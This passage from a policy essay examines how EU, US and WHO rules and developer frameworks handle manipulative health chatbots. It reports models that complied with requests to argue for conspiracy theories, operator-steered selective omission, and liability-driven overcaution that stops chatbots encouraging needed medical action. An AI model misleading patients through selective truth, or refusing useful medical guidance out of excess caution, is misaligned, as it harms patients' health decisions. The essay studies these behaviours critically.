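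In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) says that one prominent notice at the start is usually enough. In riskier settings, including health advice, it considers reminders during the conversation likely to be necessary. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" doesn't count as notice.

These disclosures tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not what it is designed to get them to do, and experiments have found that knowing an argument comes from an AI does little to weaken it. The guidelines also require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or purchases, to disclose whom they act for. If the wellness coach could place orders, it might have to say that it acts for the supplement company, but this requirement doesn't seem to cover a coach that only talks. The European Commission points out that a company can disclose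 everything Article 50 requires and still break Article 5.

### The code for the most advanced models

The Act also makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta declined. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model.

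The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It emphasises conversations with several exchanges and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect". This definition fits a chatbot with a hidden goal fairly well, but it fits the statin answer poorly because nobody was targeting the woman. A systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but a much older model could have written that answer.

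Two of the code's other duties could still help patients. Signatories must get qualified outsiders to test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe or they search properly and find no suitable tester. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 10 days of learning that their model contributed to a death, or 15 days if it contributed to serious harm to someone's health. A developer could report a case like the one Bowen Wan's parents allege, in which a chatbot designed a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug. It would not report a heart attack that happened six years after a patient skipped a statin, because nobody would connect the two.

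### What developers promise

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

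In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the threshold as exploratory and illustrates the danger by comparing a model that gives a person facts for a well-informed health decision with one that uses fear to pressure them into an ill-informed one. The supplement seller's chatbot falls between the two because it gives the woman facts but leaves her ill-informed.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it as one of four dangers. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework is meant for harms that are on the scale of thousands of deaths and are either sudden or impossible to remedy. Slanted health advice could conceivably cause that many deaths, but they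 would occur one by one over many years.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Its 2025 versions forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. This describes selective truth well, but the agenda in the supplement case belongs to the operator. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses operators more directly. Under it, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Operators may restrict the subjects Claude discusses but may not turn it against the user's basic interests. Anthropic's usage policy also requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches consumers. It exempts wellness advice on subjects such as sleep and nutrition, and the supplement company would no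 doubt claim that exemption for its coach.

These commitments are a poor guide to how the models behave. Google has the most explicit threshold, yet Kowal and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro much more willing to argue for extreme views than the GPT and Claude models they tested. When Costello and colleagues told models to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did. GPT-5.2 mostly resisted, although its developer had removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks. Part of the explanation is that a threshold like Google's measures how much damage a model's persuasion could do, while these tests measure whether the model agrees to try, so a model can stay below the threshold and still comply with a supplement seller's request.

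### Where advertisements may appear

OpenAI keeps advertisements in ChatGPT away from health topics, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would not carry advertisements. Google allows them beside health questions in its AI Mode. These policies cover the developers' own products. When a pharmacy builds an app on one of their models, it is both operator and advertiser. It can promote its products within the answers themselves, which a rule separating advertisements from answers would not prevent.

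Older laws on drug advertising don't fill this gap. The EU bans advertising prescription medicines to the public. The United States allows it but requires the manufacturer to present a drug's benefits and risks in a balanced way. Both rules were written for messages from a company to a person. In the *Lancet Digital Health* experiment, the models read the advertisement and then repeated many of its arguments as their own reasons. A patient who got such an answer might hear about the drug's benefits but not its risks, and it isn't clear whether the manufacturer or the developer would be responsible.

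### The United States

American regulators treat a health chatbot largely according to what its maker says it is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only when the users are health professionals.

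Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, describe how this lets a company avoid a review before sale by marketing a chatbot as a wellness product, even if in practice the chatbot assesses symptoms or advises on medicines. They propose that regulators judge a system by what it enables people to do, not by how the company markets it. By that standard, the wellness coach would no longer count as a wellness product once it discussed the flu vaccine.

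The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can act regardless of how the company describes its product. Its long-standing policy treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or significant harm, so this rule fits true but selective sales talk better than Article 5 does. Evidence is harder to find than for a television advertisement, which an investigator can watch, because the chatbot's answer to the 68-year-old woman exists only in her conversation and the company's records.

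State laws mostly deal with false claims of professional authority. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. An Illinois law from August 2025 forbids companies from offering therapy conducted by AI. An AI wellness coach that is never presented as a doctor or therapist complies with both laws.

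Utah comes closest to regulating persuasion itself. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires a chatbot that promotes a product to label the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it. The law also bars the company from using what people type to decide which product to advertise to them or how to present it. Applied to supplements, the second rule would have stopped the company from using the woman's doubts to sell to her. But the law covers only mental health chatbots, and it would not help her if the chatbot argued against the vaccine without mentioning a product.

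### What the World Health Organization recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise governments. In guidance on large AI models published in January 2024, it recommended that a regulator assess models intended for health care. It also called for mandatory independent audits of widely used models after their release, with published results for groups such as older or disabled people.

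The WHO's 1988 criteria for promoting medicines rule out omissions that are likely to lead to medically unjustified use or undue risk. The herbal shop that left out the interaction between St John's wort and the contraceptive pill would fail this test. However, the criteria were written to prevent overuse, whereas the statin answer put someone off a drug she needed.

### Proposals for health chatbots

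Most proposals for closing these gaps are untested. Liu and Liu call their framework partly anticipatory, and they separate the parts that rest on evidence from those that rest on ethical principle or are only designs. They propose a certification scheme based on what a chatbot demonstrably does, so that developers can't avoid certification by labelling the chatbot as something else. The requirements would get stricter with the severity and urgency of the medical problems the chatbot handles, how hard its mistakes are to reverse, how easily users can act on its advice, and how many people it reaches. The statin answer scores high on ease of action, because users can simply not take the tablets, and on the number of people reached.

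*Independent testing* would have to look for missing facts as well as false ones. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 evaluation of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented information and 3.45% had clinically significant omissions. The evaluation did not cover conversations, but a test that counted only false statements would have missed the more common fault. In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* (2025), Ruani proposes scoring answers on 36 measures, grouped under incompleteness, deceptiveness, inaccuracy and potential for harm. She describes a man who ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning after he asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt and it suggested sodium bromide. When his clinicians repeated the question, ChatGPT again suggested bromide and did not warn that it is toxic.

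Testers should also test each country and topic separately. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues found different effects in India than in Britain and the United States, and King reports that success at manipulation in one subject did not predict success in another. Medical facts also vary by country, so an answer about which vaccine a 68-year-old can get, or what it will cost her, may be complete in one country and misleading in another.

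*Audit trails* would help the FTC gather evidence. An operator would have to keep every version of its system prompt and any advertisements or web pages that the model read before answering. A regulator could then ask the model the same question with and without the operator's instructions and see what the instructions removed from the answer. Operators would not have to store patients' conversations, which matters because American health privacy law generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots.

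*Second-opinion prompts* would suggest checking the chatbot's advice with another source when someone is about to act on it, for instance by stopping a drug. A pharmacist or an official leaflet would be a better source than another chatbot, which may share the first one's slant, as the six models tested after the Sichuan experiment did. People will probably learn to ignore the prompt if it appears in every conversation.

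*Monitoring after release* needs two separate systems. One collects reports of individual injuries, which can reveal something as unusual as bromide poisoning because a single case is enough to raise the alarm. Such reports would miss a small rise in heart attacks among people discouraged from taking statins, so a health service would also need a comparison of large groups like the one at the Sichuan hospital.

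*Disclosure of commercial interests* should not be patients' only protection, because "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales of promoted books. A more informative notice would describe the operator's instructions to the chatbot, for example "This assistant recommends our own products and does not discuss interactions with medicines". Few companies would want to publish such an instruction, so some might change it.

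### Whether strict rules would block vaccine advice

Rules against persuasion could also stop useful chatbots, such as the one that led more Chinese parents to book HPV vaccinations for their daughters. A developer that fears a large fine may decide it is safest to build a model that never encourages anyone to take any medical action. The Sichuan chatbot may be an early example, since Chen and colleagues attribute its caution about medicines to developers' fear of liability. Stricter liability could make other chatbots similarly cautious.

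The European ban allows useful persuasion. According to the European Commission, open and accurate arguments that appeal to both reason and emotion are lawful, and an honest vaccine chatbot needs nothing else. The Commission even allows a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, on the grounds that some temporary discomfort is not significant harm. That is too generous, because by the same reasoning Article 5 would allow a chatbot to exaggerate the danger of measles to frighten a father into vaccinating his daughter. A health service should follow a stricter standard than the ban, since it will need that father's trust again.

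A duty to be complete would restrict how a chatbot persuades without restricting what it recommends. The vaccine chatbot could still openly encourage parents to vaccinate, as long as it covered the benefits, the risks and the alternatives. It is encouraging that limiting GPT-4o to the truth hardly weakened its arguments against conspiracy theories, but being complete requires more than being truthful. Some parents may decide against a vaccine when they read that it can cause fever, and no trial has measured how many. Researchers could find out by running a vaccine trial in which half the parents use a chatbot with this duty and half use one without it.

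Such a duty would have to apply to benefits as well as risks. If Chen and colleagues are right about liability, developers now face less of it when their systems are too cautious than when they are not cautious enough. A rule that penalised leaving out a benefit as heavily as leaving out a side effect would remove the incentive to be too cautious. It would also cover the woman with the statin, even though nobody was selling her anything.
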